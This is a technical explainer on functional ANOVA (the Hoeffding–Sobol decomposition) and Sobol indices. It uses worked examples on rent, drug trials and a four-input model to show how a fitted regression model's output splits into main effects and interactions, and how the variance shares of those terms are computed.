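# Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices: finding which inputs and interactions a fitted regression model depends on

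## What it means for a fitted model to depend on an input

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) expresses a function of several inputs as a sum of simpler functions: a constant, one function for each input, one for each pair of inputs, and so on. Sobol indices give the share of the output's variance that each term accounts for. Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948, and Ilya Sobol' introduced the indices in the early 1990s. Analysts now use both to find which inputs, and which combinations of inputs, a machine-learned model depends on.

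### Regression models and their formulas

A regression model is a function that takes numbers as inputs and predicts another number. The inputs might be the size and location of a flat, and the output its predicted rent. A learning method searches a large family of functions for one that predicts recorded examples well. The function it finds is the fitted model, written $f$.

The fitted model is distinct from the process that produced the examples. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes that process as an unknown true function plus random noise, and the fitted model as an approximation of the function from finite data. The approximation may be poor, and the model may ignore an input that matters in the process or rely on one that does not.

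Some fitted models are easy to read. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) predicts the mathematics grades of Portuguese school students, on a scale from 0 to 20, from their grades in Portuguese. The linear model is $10.46 + 0.77x$, where $x$ is the student's Portuguese grade minus the average one. A student with an average grade in Portuguese gets a prediction of 10.46, and each further point adds 0.77. The paper then fits a three-layer neural network to all the available student attributes. The average squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but the formula now consists of three large matrices of weights, with a nonlinear function applied after each. A high value of one weight can raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

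Even a short formula can mention inputs it doesn't depend on. The expression $(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2 - 4x_1x_2 + x_3$ equals $x_3$, because the other terms cancel. In a network with thousands of weights, nobody can spot such cancellations by eye, whether exact or approximate. The alternative is to feed the model inputs and study how its outputs vary.

### Averages, variance and dependence

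Suppose a fitted model predicts a flat's monthly rent in hundreds of euros. The input $x_1$ is 1 for a large flat and 0 for a small one, and $x_2$ is 1 for a flat with a balcony and 0 for one without. The model is $f(x) = 10 + 4x_1 + 2x_2$. Two towns have different mixes of flats.

| Flat | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Predicted rent | Share in town A | Share in town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no balcony | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25% | 40% |
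| Small, balcony | 0 | 1 | 12 | 25% | 10% |
| Large, no balcony | 1 | 0 | 14 | 25% | 10% |
| Large, balcony | 1 | 1 | 16 | 25% | 40% |

Each of the last two columns is an input distribution: a statement of how probable each combination of inputs is.

The **average** of the output, written $E[f(x)]$, is the sum of the predictions, each weighted by its probability. In town A it is $(10 + 12 + 14 + 16)/4 = 13$.

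The **variance**, $\mathrm{Var}(f(x))$, is the average squared distance of the predictions from their average. The four predictions in town A differ from their average of 13 by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so their variance is $(9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5$.

**Covariance** measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. In town B both inputs equal 1 in 40% of flats, so their product averages 0.4. Each input averages 0.5, so the covariance is $0.4 - 0.25 = 0.15$. In town A the covariance is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$.

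A **conditional average** is an average over only the cases where an input has a given value. In town A, the average predicted rent is 15 for large flats, written $E[f(x) \mid x_1 = 1] = 15$, and 11 for small flats. The gap of 4 matches the coefficient of $x_1$. In town B, the same two averages are 15.6 and 10.4. The gap there is 5.2 because large flats usually have balconies, so it also includes some of the balcony's contribution to rent.

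Inputs are **independent** when knowing one of them doesn't change the probabilities of the others. In town A, half of the large flats and half of the small flats have a balcony, so size and having a balcony are independent. In town B, 80% of the large flats and 20% of the small flats have one, so the two inputs are **dependent**. Dependent inputs are usually correlated, meaning that their covariance is not zero, but they don't have to be. For example, if $x_1$ is equally likely to be $-1$, 0 or 1 and $x_2$ is its square, their covariance is zero even though $x_1$ determines $x_2$.

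The model is the same in both towns, but the variance of its output is 5 in town A and 7.4 in town B. In either town, size alone would contribute 4 and balcony alone would contribute 1. The other 2.4 in town B comes from their covariance. Dependent inputs cause trouble because there is no obvious way to attribute this part of the variance to either input.

### Main effects and interactions

The terms "main effect" and "interaction" come from the design of experiments. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes a trial that illustrates both. Women with vulvodynia, a chronic pain condition, randomly received either oral desipramine or an oral placebo, and either a cream containing the local anaesthetic lidocaine or a placebo cream, making four groups. To measure the main effect of desipramine, the researchers compare everyone who took it with everyone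 who did not, whichever cream they used. If desipramine works better or worse in patients who also get lidocaine, the two treatments interact.

Inputs often interact little or not at all. *Maximizing blood pressure lowering effects*, a review of drugs for hypertension, reports that two drugs together lower blood pressure by nearly the sum of what each achieves alone. *A guide to creating design matrices for gene expression experiments* gives an example with an interaction. Treatment I raises the measured activity of a gene by 1.09 over the untreated level, treatment II by 1.97, and the two together by 3.87. The separate effects add up to 3.06, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.81.

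An interaction can also be negative. In the scenarios of *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments*, if two drugs each have an effect of 1, an interaction of $-1$ means that the pair works no better than either drug alone, and one of $-2$ means that the drugs cancel each other out. An interaction of $+2$ gives a joint effect of 4, twice the sum of the separate effects.

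Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact in a fitted model $f$ when $f$ cannot be written as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. If both inputs take only the values 0 and 1, they interact exactly when $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$ is nonzero. This sum is $16 - 14 - 12 + 10 = 0$ for the rent model, so its inputs do not interact, and 0.81 for the gene, so its inputs do.

When inputs interact, the size of a main effect depends on the input distribution. Treatment I adds 1.09 in samples without treatment II and 1.90 in samples with it. If half of the samples get treatment II, independently of treatment I, the effect of treatment I averages about 1.50. If nine in ten do, it averages about 1.82, even though the gene responds to each combination of treatments in the same way.

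In the extreme case there are no main effects. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, consider the product of two independent random signs, each equally likely to be $-1$ or 1. The product averages zero whether the first sign is 1 or $-1$, so someone who recorded only the first sign and the output would find no connection between them, even though flipping either sign always flips the output.

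### Three questions about one input

Asking whether a model depends on an input can mean asking whether its formula uses the input, how much of the output's variation is associated with the input, or whether the input matters in the real process that produced the data. These three questions can have different answers for the same model and input.

A model does not use an input if changing that input never changes the output, whatever values the other inputs have. *Learning and Leveraging Anisotropy Parameters in ANOVA Approximation* (2025) gives an example with nine inputs, five of which do not appear in the formula. Whether an input is used is a yes-or-no property that does not depend on probabilities, and it indicates little about how much the input affects the output. *SCAN* (2026) presents a neural network built from small components, each meant to depend on only a few inputs. Training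 pushes most of the weights that select inputs close to zero, but the softmax that produces those weights never returns exactly zero. Strictly speaking, every component therefore uses every input until the method deletes the weights below a small threshold.

How much of the output's variation is associated with an input depends on the input distribution as well as on $f$, and *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) leaves the choice of that distribution to the user. For example, suppose $f(x) = 100x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs are independent. If $x_1$ has a variance of 0.0001 and $x_2$ has a variance of 25, then $x_1$ contributes $100^2 \times 0.0001 = 1$ to the variance of the output and $x_2$ contributes 25, so $x_1$ accounts for about 4% of the total. If the variance of $x_1$ is 1 instead, its share exceeds 99%.

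A model can use its inputs even when its output does not vary over the data. One of Ewald and colleagues' counterexamples is the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ on data in which $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. The output is zero for every such record, so there is no variation to attribute to either input. The formula still uses both inputs, because its output is nonzero whenever they differ.

A model's predictions can also correlate with an input the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then applied two versions of a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The version that breaks the correlations between inputs gave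 body mass index no credit, while the version that preserves them gave it some, because it correlates with inputs the model uses. Both results are valid. A person's body mass index carries information about what the model will predict, even though changing it in the record would not change the prediction.

A model's dependence on an input may not match that input's effect in the world. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, modelled the risk of death among 14,199 patients with pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model had correctly learned a real pattern in the data, but asthma itself does not lower the risk of death, so using the model to decide whom to send home would be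 dangerous.

Analyzing $f$ alone cannot expose this kind of error. Ewald and colleagues point out that Sobol indices use only the prediction function, not the true outcomes. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) class functional ANOVA among the methods that accept the fitted function as it is. They distinguish it from measures of how much an input improves predictive accuracy and from causal measures, which describe what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the input. They consider only the causal measures to be about science.

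Drawing conclusions about the world from a fitted model takes two steps. The first goes from the model to associations in the data. When a learning method minimises squared error, the best possible model is the conditional average of the outcome given the inputs, so Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a model close to this ideal can reveal associations in the data. The second step goes from association to cause, and it requires more than good prediction. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. The estimates may be good, but raising a student's grade would not change how long that student had studied. For a causal reading, Zhao and Hastie require a model that predicts well, domain knowledge in the form of a diagram of what causes what, and a suitable way of plotting the model.

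Such a reading assumes, among other things, that no unrecorded common cause drives both the input and the outcome. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, observes that this always holds when the outcome is the model's own output, because the inputs fully determine that output. If the outcome is instead a patient's survival, the analyst has to justify the assumption.

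Functional ANOVA therefore addresses use and variation directly, because both concern only $f$, which the analyst has, and an input distribution, which the analyst can choose or estimate. Its results support conclusions about the world only under further assumptions like those above. It also requires running the model at chosen inputs. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), a method for cases where outsiders cannot run the model, uses the data and the recorded predictions instead, and does not aim for explanations that are faithful to the model itself.

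Which question to ask depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues contrast two cases. A loan applicant refused by a bank's model needs to know which inputs affect that model's output. A biologist looking for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs has no interest in one fitted model among many that predict equally well.

### Notation

The symbols below largely follow Potts and Weidensager (2024), in *ANOVA-boosting for Random Fourier Features*.

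| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $f$ | the fitted model |
| $d$ | the number of inputs |
| $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ | the inputs |
| $[d]$ | the set of all input numbers, $\{1, \ldots, d\}$ |
| $u$ | a set of input numbers, such as $\{1, 3\}$ |
| $\lvert u \rvert$ | how many inputs the set $u$ contains |
| $x_u$ | the inputs in $u$ only |
| $f_u$ | the term of the decomposition that belongs to $u$ |

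If $x = (5, 2, 7)$ and $u = \{1, 3\}$, then $x_u = (5, 7)$. The term $f_u$ is a function of $x_u$ alone, and its order is $\lvert u \rvert$. The order-zero term, $f_\varnothing$, is a constant. Terms of order one, such as $f_{\{2\}}$, are main effects, and terms of order two or more are interactions. All averages, variances and covariances are over the input distribution.

The decomposition has one term for every subset of the inputs, so a model with $d$ inputs has $2^d$ terms. Three inputs give eight terms: the constant, three main effects, three pairs and one triple. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs, so a full decomposition would have about 70 trillion terms, 1,035 of them for pairs. Caruana and colleagues built their model from 46 main effects and ten pairs. On that dataset, it predicted slightly better than a random forest, a standard method that doesn't restrict interactions in this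 way.

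## Splitting a function into main effects and interactions

There are infinitely many ways to write a function as a sum of a constant, main effects and interactions. Take the product of two inputs. For every number $c$,

$$x_1x_2 = (x_1-c)(x_2-c) + cx_1 + cx_2 - c^2.$$

With $c = 0$, the right-hand side is a single interaction, with no main effects. With $c = 1$, it has the main effects $x_1$ and $x_2$, the interaction $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$ and the constant $-1$. With $c = 100$, each main effect rises by 100 per unit of its input. All of these sums equal $x_1x_2$ at every point, so no data about the function could distinguish between them. Statisticians call such terms "not identifiable", and their sizes are meaningless until a rule fixes them.

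The value of $c$ does not affect whether the two inputs interact. For $(x_1-c)(x_2-c)$, the sum $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$ equals 1 for every $c$, because any part that depends on only one input cancels out. The value of $c$ only affects how much of the function goes into the main effects and the constant.

### The zero-average rule

In the classical decomposition, which is for independent inputs, every term except the constant must average to zero over each of its own inputs. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, uses this rule as the definition of the decomposition. Let $E_j$ stand for averaging over $x_j$ alone while the other inputs stay fixed. The rule is then

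$$E_j[f_u(x_u)] = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \text{ in } u.$$

For a main effect, this only means that its average is zero. For a pair, the term $f_{\{1,2\}}$ must average to zero over $x_1$ at every fixed value of $x_2$, and over $x_2$ at every fixed value of $x_1$. Suppose both inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the proposed interaction is $x_1x_2 + x_1$. Its overall average is zero, but its average over $x_2$ at a fixed $x_1$ is $x_1$, so the $x_1$ term has to move into the main effect of $x_1$. Purification, an algorithm for trained models, makes such moves systematically.

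The rule also determines the value of $c$ in the opening example. Suppose both inputs have mean $m$. Averaging $(x_1-c)(x_2-c)$ over $x_1$ gives $(m-c)(x_2-c)$, which is zero for every $x_2$ only if $c = m$. The interaction is therefore $(x_1-m)(x_2-m)$, the main effects are $m(x_1-m)$ and $m(x_2-m)$, and the constant is $m^2$. If the inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, then $m = 0$ and the product $x_1x_2$ is a pure interaction. If they are uniform on $[0,1]$, then $m = 1/2$ and each input has a main effect with slope $1/2$.

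### Calculating the terms

The rule leads directly to a way of calculating the terms. Suppose that $f$ is a sum of terms that obey it, and average both sides over every input except $x_1$. Any term that contains another input averages to zero, so only the constant and the main effect of $x_1$ remain:

$$E[f(x) \mid x_1] = f_\varnothing + f_1(x_1).$$

Here $f_1$ is short for $f_{\{1\}}$, and $f_{12}$ will be short for $f_{\{1,2\}}$. Averaging over every input except $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves four terms, $f_\varnothing + f_1 + f_2 + f_{12}$, and so on for larger sets. Solving these equations from the smallest set upwards gives

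$$f_\varnothing = E[f(x)],$$
$$f_1(x_1) = E[f(x) \mid x_1] - f_\varnothing,$$
$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = E[f(x) \mid x_1,x_2] - f_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2) - f_\varnothing.$$

For any set $u$, the formula is

$$f_u(x_u) = E[f(x) \mid x_u] - \sum_{v \subsetneq u} f_v(x_v),$$

where the sum runs over all sets $v$ that contain some but not all of the inputs in $u$, including the empty set. Potts and Weidensager define the terms by this recursion. Each term is what remains of a conditional average after subtracting everything that smaller sets already account for.

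It is also possible to calculate a term without first calculating the smaller ones. Substituting the formulas for $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_\varnothing$ into the one for $f_{12}$ gives

$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = E[f(x) \mid x_1,x_2] - E[f(x) \mid x_1] - E[f(x) \mid x_2] + E[f(x)].$$

The general version, which *Learning multivariate functions with low-dimensional structures using polynomial bases* (2019) uses in its proofs, is an alternating sum of conditional averages:

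$$f_u(x_u) = \sum_{v \subseteq u} (-1)^{|u|-|v|}\, E[f(x) \mid x_v].$$

The sign is plus if an even number of the inputs in $u$ are missing from $v$, and minus if an odd number are. The recursion makes $E[f(x) \mid x_v]$ equal to the sum of all terms $f_w$ with $w \subseteq v$, so each $f_w$ appears in the alternating sum once for every set $v$ with $w \subseteq v \subseteq u$. If $u$ has $k$ more inputs than $w$, the signs of these appearances add up to $(1-1)^k$, which is zero unless $k = 0$. Every term except $f_u$ therefore cancels, so the two formulas agree.

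### A worked example

Consider the fitted model

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_3$$

with four inputs, of which the model does not use $x_4$. All four are independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$. Each input then averages 0, and its square averages $1/3$. The table gives the constant, all four main effects and two of the six pairs.

| Inputs held fixed | Conditional average of $f$ | Term |
|---|---|---|
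| none | $1/3$ | $f_\varnothing = 1/3$ |
| $x_1$ | $x_1 + 1/3$ | $f_1 = x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $x_2^2$ | $f_2 = x_2^2 - 1/3$ |
| $x_3$ | $1/3$ | $f_3 = 0$ |
| $x_4$ | $1/3$ | $f_4 = 0$ |
| $x_1, x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2^2$ | $f_{12} = 0$ |
| $x_1, x_3$ | $x_1 + 2x_1x_3 + 1/3$ | $f_{13} = 2x_1x_3$ |

The other nine terms are zero, which leaves four of the sixteen. At the point $x = (0.5, -1, 1, 0.3)$, for example, the model's output is $0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5$. This is the sum of $1/3$ from the constant, 0.5 from $f_1$, $2/3$ from $f_2$ and 1 from $f_{13}$.

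The input $x_3$ has no main effect, even though the model uses it. Raising $x_3$ raises the output when $x_1$ is positive and lowers it by as much when $x_1$ is negative, so these effects cancel on average. $x_3$ affects the output only through the interaction term $f_{13}$. Every term involving an unused input such as $x_4$ is zero. Fixing $x_4$ never changes a conditional average, so in the alternating sum for any set containing $x_4$, each average with $x_4$ fixed cancels the matching average without it.

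### Why the terms are orthogonal and unique

The calculation started from the assumption that a suitable set of terms exists. The proof that it does exist has two parts.

The terms add up to $f$. Fixing every input leaves nothing to average over, so $E[f(x) \mid x] = f(x)$. The recursive formula for the set of all inputs therefore defines the highest-order term as $f$ minus all the other terms.

The terms also satisfy the zero-average rule, so $f_u$ averages to zero over $x_j$ for every input $j$ in $u$. The sets in the alternating sum for $f_u$ can be paired as $v$ and $v \cup \{j\}$, where $v$ does not contain $j$. Averaging $E[f(x) \mid x_v, x_j]$ over $x_j$ gives $E[f(x) \mid x_v]$, the other term in the pair. The two have opposite signs, so they cancel, and the whole sum averages to zero.

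Orthogonality follows from the rule. Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero. Let $u$ and $v$ be different sets. One of them contains an input that the other lacks, so suppose that $j$ is in $u$ but not in $v$. Hold all the inputs except $x_j$ fixed. Then $f_v$ is a constant, and

$$E_j[f_u f_v] = f_v\, E_j[f_u] = 0.$$

This holds for any values of the other inputs, so it also holds after averaging over them. In the worked example, the product of $f_1$ and $f_{13}$ is $2x_1^2x_3$. It averages to zero because $x_3$ does, even though both terms contain $x_1$.

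Independence is necessary for this argument because it gives $x_j$ the same distribution at every setting of the other inputs. Orthogonality then makes the covariance between any two terms zero, so the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the terms. If the inputs are dependent, the terms cannot in general all be orthogonal to one another, and the generalized decomposition imposes weaker conditions on them.

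To show that the terms are unique, suppose that someone finds another set of functions $h_u$ that add up to $f$ and obey the rule. Average their sum over all the inputs outside some set $u$. Any $h_w$ that contains an input outside $u$ vanishes, which leaves

$$E[f(x) \mid x_u] = \sum_{w \subseteq u} h_w(x_w).$$

For the empty set, this equation gives $h_\varnothing = E[f(x)] = f_\varnothing$. For a single input, it gives $h_i = E[f(x) \mid x_i] - f_\varnothing = f_i$. The same step works for pairs, then triples, and so on, so every $h_u$ equals $f_u$, except possibly on a set of points with total probability zero.

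None of this requires $f$ to be smooth, or the inputs to be uniform or even numerical. Owen (2017), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, notes that the decomposition extends to any function of independent inputs, even infinitely many, as long as the function's square has a finite average.

### The terms as least-squares fits

The terms are also the result of a series of least-squares fits, each of which looks for the function with the smallest average squared error. The simplest fit approximates $f$ by a constant $a$. Its average squared error is

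$$E[(f(x)-a)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(f(x)) + (E[f(x)]-a)^2,$$

which is smallest when $a$ is the average of $f$. The best constant is therefore $f_\varnothing$.

The next step is to approximate $f$ by a function of $x_1$, which can take a different value at each $x_1$. The same argument therefore applies separately to the points that share a value of $x_1$, and the best prediction there is the average of $f$ over those points, $E[f(x) \mid x_1]$. Subtracting $f_\varnothing$ from this average gives $f_1$, the best fit to the remainder $f - f_\varnothing$. In general, as *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* notes, the best prediction of $f$ from the inputs in $u$ is the sum of all terms $f_v$ with $v \subseteq u$.

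When inputs are dependent, fitting several main effects together usually gives different functions from fitting them one at a time. In town B, the rent gap is 5.2 when size is fitted alone and 4.4 when balcony is fitted alone. These add up to 9.6, although the most expensive flat costs only 6 more than the cheapest, because each gap includes part of the other input's effect. In town A, where the inputs are independent, the gaps are 4 and 2, which add up to exactly 6.

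For independent inputs, the constant plus the main effects, called the additive part of $f$, is the best approximation to $f$ without interactions, as measured by mean squared error. Let $h$ be any additive function. The error $f - h$ is the sum of all the interactions in $f$ plus the difference between the additive part of $f$ and $h$. Every interaction is orthogonal to every function of one input, because it contains at least one other input over which it averages to zero. The two parts of the error are therefore orthogonal, so the mean squared error is the sum of their mean squares. The choice of $h$ affects only the second part, which is zero exactly when $h$ is the additive part of $f$.

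In the worked example, the best additive approximation is $x_1 + x_2^2$. Its error is $2x_1x_3$, whose mean square is $4 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = 4/9$. Fitting functions of pairs of inputs to this error gives $f_{13} = 2x_1x_3$ and zero for every other pair.

The same reasoning applies to any maximum order. Stopping at pairs, for example, gives the best approximation that has no interactions among three or more inputs. Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, define the decomposition through this minimisation problem. They consider terms of up to order three sufficient in most applications. This depends on the functions people tend to study, since a function can mathematically be a single interaction among all of its inputs.

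### The terms change with the input distribution

The zero-average rule refers to averages over the input distribution, so a different distribution gives different terms for the same model. In the worked example, the main effect of $x_1$ is

$$f_1(x_1) = (1 + 2E[x_3])\,x_1.$$

If the distribution of $x_1$ stays the same but $x_3$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ instead of $[-1,1]$, the average of $x_3$ is one half and the main effect of $x_1$ doubles to $2x_1$. If $x_3$ is instead uniform on $[-1,0]$, its average is minus one half and $x_1$ has no main effect. The interaction is then $2x_1(x_3 + \tfrac12)$, which includes the $x_1$ term that was previously a main effect.

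Potts and Weidensager give an example in which both distributions change. Their function is a product, $f(x) = g_1(x_1)\,g_2(x_2)$, where

$$g_1(x_1) = \frac{|x_1|}{(1+x_1^2)^2}, \qquad g_2(x_2) = \max(1-|x_2|,\, 0).$$

Write $\bar g_1$ and $\bar g_2$ for the averages of the two factors. The terms of any product of this kind are

$$f_\varnothing = \bar g_1 \bar g_2, \quad f_1 = (g_1 - \bar g_1)\,\bar g_2, \quad f_2 = \bar g_1\,(g_2 - \bar g_2), \quad f_{12} = (g_1 - \bar g_1)(g_2 - \bar g_2).$$

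Potts and Weidensager calculate the averages and the constant for inputs that are uniform on $[-1,1]$ and for Gaussian inputs with average 0 and variance 1. The lower rows of the table use these averages to split the output $f = 0.25$ at the point $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

| | Uniform | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar g_1$ | 0.25 | 0.2148 |
| $\bar g_2$ | 0.5 | 0.3687 |
| $f_\varnothing$ | 0.125 | 0.0792 |
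| $f_1(1)$ | 0 | 0.0130 |
| $f_2(0)$ | 0.125 | 0.1356 |
| $f_{12}(1,0)$ | 0 | 0.0222 |
| Sum of the four terms | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average of $g_2$ is lower for Gaussian inputs mainly because about a third of their values lie outside $[-1,1]$, where $g_2$ is zero. The main effect of $x_1$ is a multiple of $\bar g_2$, so it is about 36% steeper under the uniform distribution than under the Gaussian. When the function is a product, changing the input distribution can only shift and rescale the main effects. Potts and Weidensager add that the distribution can have much more influence on more complicated functions. A list of terms is therefore incomplete unless it states the input distribution used to compute them.

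### Fixing inputs instead of averaging over them

The anchored decomposition avoids the input distribution altogether. The analyst picks a reference point $a$, called the anchor, and sets the other inputs to their values there instead of averaging over them. The constant is the output at the anchor, $f^*_\varnothing = f(a)$. With two inputs, the other terms are

$$f^*_1(x_1) = f(x_1,a_2) - f(a_1,a_2),$$
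$$f^*_2(x_2) = f(a_1,x_2) - f(a_1,a_2),$$
$$f^*_{12}(x_1,x_2) = f(x_1,x_2) - f(x_1,a_2) - f(a_1,x_2) + f(a_1,a_2).$$

The signs follow the same pattern as in the alternating sum of conditional averages, and Gao and Zhao describe the identity as a case of the inclusion-exclusion principle, which corrects for double counting. Each term must be zero whenever one of its inputs equals that input's anchor value, a rule that replaces the zero-average rule. With the anchor at $(c,c)$, the product $x_1x_2$ has the same interaction as in the opening example, $(x_1-c)(x_2-c)$. Its main effects are $c(x_1-c)$ and $c(x_2-c)$, and its constant is $c^2$.

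One general formula covers both decompositions. Let $P_j$ be an operation that removes $x_j$ from a function, either by averaging over it or by setting it to $a_j$, and let $I$ be the operation that changes nothing. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) gives the terms as

$$f_u = \Big(\prod_{j \in u}(I - P_j)\Big)\Big(\prod_{j \notin u} P_j\Big) f.$$

The second product removes every input outside $u$. For each input in $u$, the factor $I - P_j$ then subtracts the part of the function that doesn't depend on it. The formula requires the operations to give the same result in any order, which is true both for setting inputs to fixed values and for averaging over independent inputs. Owen refers readers to *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2009) for a unified treatment.

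The gene experiment described earlier used an anchored decomposition, with the untreated sample as the anchor and an interaction of 0.81. The classical decomposition splits the same total of 3.87 differently. If each treatment goes to half of the samples, independently of the other, the constant is 1.73. In a sample with both treatments, the main effects are 0.75 and 1.19 and the interaction is 0.20. The main effects and interaction are smaller than in the anchored decomposition because they measure departures from an average sample, which already includes some of each treatment's effect, rather than from an untreated one. An untreated sample is a natural reference point for a doctor, but many models have no such point.

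Anchored terms take little computation. A term of order $k$ needs at most $2^k$ model evaluations per point, so a pair needs at most four. The classical terms require averaging over all the other inputs, and *Hilbert function space splittings on domains with infinitely many variables* (2016) gives this extra computation as the main reason for comparing the two decompositions. Owen considers the anchored version especially useful when a function has very many inputs and each evaluation can move only a few of them away from a default value.

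The drawback is that everything depends on one point. In the worked example, anchoring at zero gives the terms $x_1$, $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_3$, almost the same as the classical ones. Anchoring at the point where all four inputs equal 1 gives

$$f(x) = 4 + 3(x_1-1) + (x_2^2-1) + 2(x_3-1) + 2(x_1-1)(x_3-1).$$

Now $x_3$ has a main effect, and the main effect of $x_1$ is three times as steep. These terms are not orthogonal, so their variances do not add up to the variance of the output. The main effect of $x_1$ alone has a variance of 3, while the output has a variance of about 0.87. If we drop the interaction, the remaining additive approximation has an average squared error of $64/9$, sixteen times that of the classical additive approximation.

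Choosing the anchor at random does not solve the problem. If $a$ is drawn from the input distribution and the constant $f(a)$ is used to approximate $f$, the expected squared error is twice the variance of $f$, because $f(x)$ and $f(a)$ vary independently around the same average. Using that average as the constant would halve the error. *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions* (Rahman, 2013) derives bounds on the expected error for approximations that also include higher-order terms, again with a random anchor.

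### Origins and names

The decomposition arose in the study of statistics computed from random samples. Hoeffding, in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), considered what he named U-statistics. To calculate one, a statistician takes a function of a few observations and averages it over every way of choosing that many observations from the sample. The sample variance is an example, with the function $(x-y)^2/2$ applied to every pair of observations. If the observations have average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, that function decomposes as

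$$\frac{(x-y)^2}{2} = \sigma^2 + \frac{(x-\mu)^2-\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2-\sigma^2}{2} - (x-\mu)(y-\mu).$$

The inputs here are independent observations from the same distribution, so both main effects have the same formula. Hoeffding studied the variance of U-statistics and proved that their distribution approaches a normal distribution for large samples. The *Hoeffding decomposition* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains how this result follows from the decomposition. The main effects add up to a sum of independent quantities, so the central limit theorem applies to it directly.

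According to Owen, Ilya Sobol' arrived at the decomposition independently in a 1969 Russian book on numerical integration. Owen also traces the anchored decomposition to this book, as do Gao and Zhao. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990, English translation 1993), Sobol' proved a theorem about splitting a function into "summands of different dimensions" and proposed a way to estimate how sensitive the function is to any group of inputs. By 2001 he had adopted the name ANOVA.

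Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, used an "ANOVA-like decomposition" to prove that the jackknife tends to overestimate the variance of a statistic. The jackknife estimates this variance by recalculating the statistic with one observation left out at a time.

Bastian and Rabitz trace the idea back further, to Ronald Fisher's 1921 work on the analysis of variance. They call the decomposition high-dimensional model representation (HDMR), a name common in science and engineering. Others call it the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition or the Sobol decomposition. For independent inputs, these names usually refer to the classical decomposition, although some authors also count the anchored version as a form of HDMR.

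## Sobol indices as shares of variance

The terms of the classical decomposition are orthogonal, so their covariances are zero and only their variances contribute to the variance of the output. This gives the variance identity:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x)) = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \mathrm{Var}(f_u(x_u)).$$

The **Sobol index** of a set $u$ is the variance of its term divided by the variance of the output:

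$$S_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u(x_u))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The indices are never negative and add up to 1. Sobol' considered these ratios "more or less evident" and thought the main advance in his 1990 paper was a way to estimate them directly from the model's outputs.

In the worked example, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_3$ with four independent inputs, all uniform on $[-1,1]$. The three terms that vary have these variances:

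$$\mathrm{Var}(f_1) = \tfrac13, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(f_2) = \tfrac15 - \tfrac19 = \tfrac{4}{45}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(f_{13}) = 4 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac49.$$

The component variances add up to $39/45$, or about 0.867. Dividing each by this total gives the Sobol indices $S_1 = 15/39 = 0.385$, $S_2 = 4/39 = 0.103$ and $S_{13} = 20/39 = 0.513$. More than half of the variance comes from the interaction between inputs 1 and 3.

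### Indices for single inputs and groups

The **first-order index** $S_i$ is the Sobol index of a single input. Its main effect is $E[f(x) \mid x_i]$ minus a constant, and subtracting a constant does not change a variance, so

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f(x) \mid x_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

This ratio also measures how much less uncertain the output becomes, on average, once someone knows $x_i$. The reason is the law of total variance:

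$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x)) = \mathrm{Var}(E[f(x) \mid x_i]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid x_i)].$$

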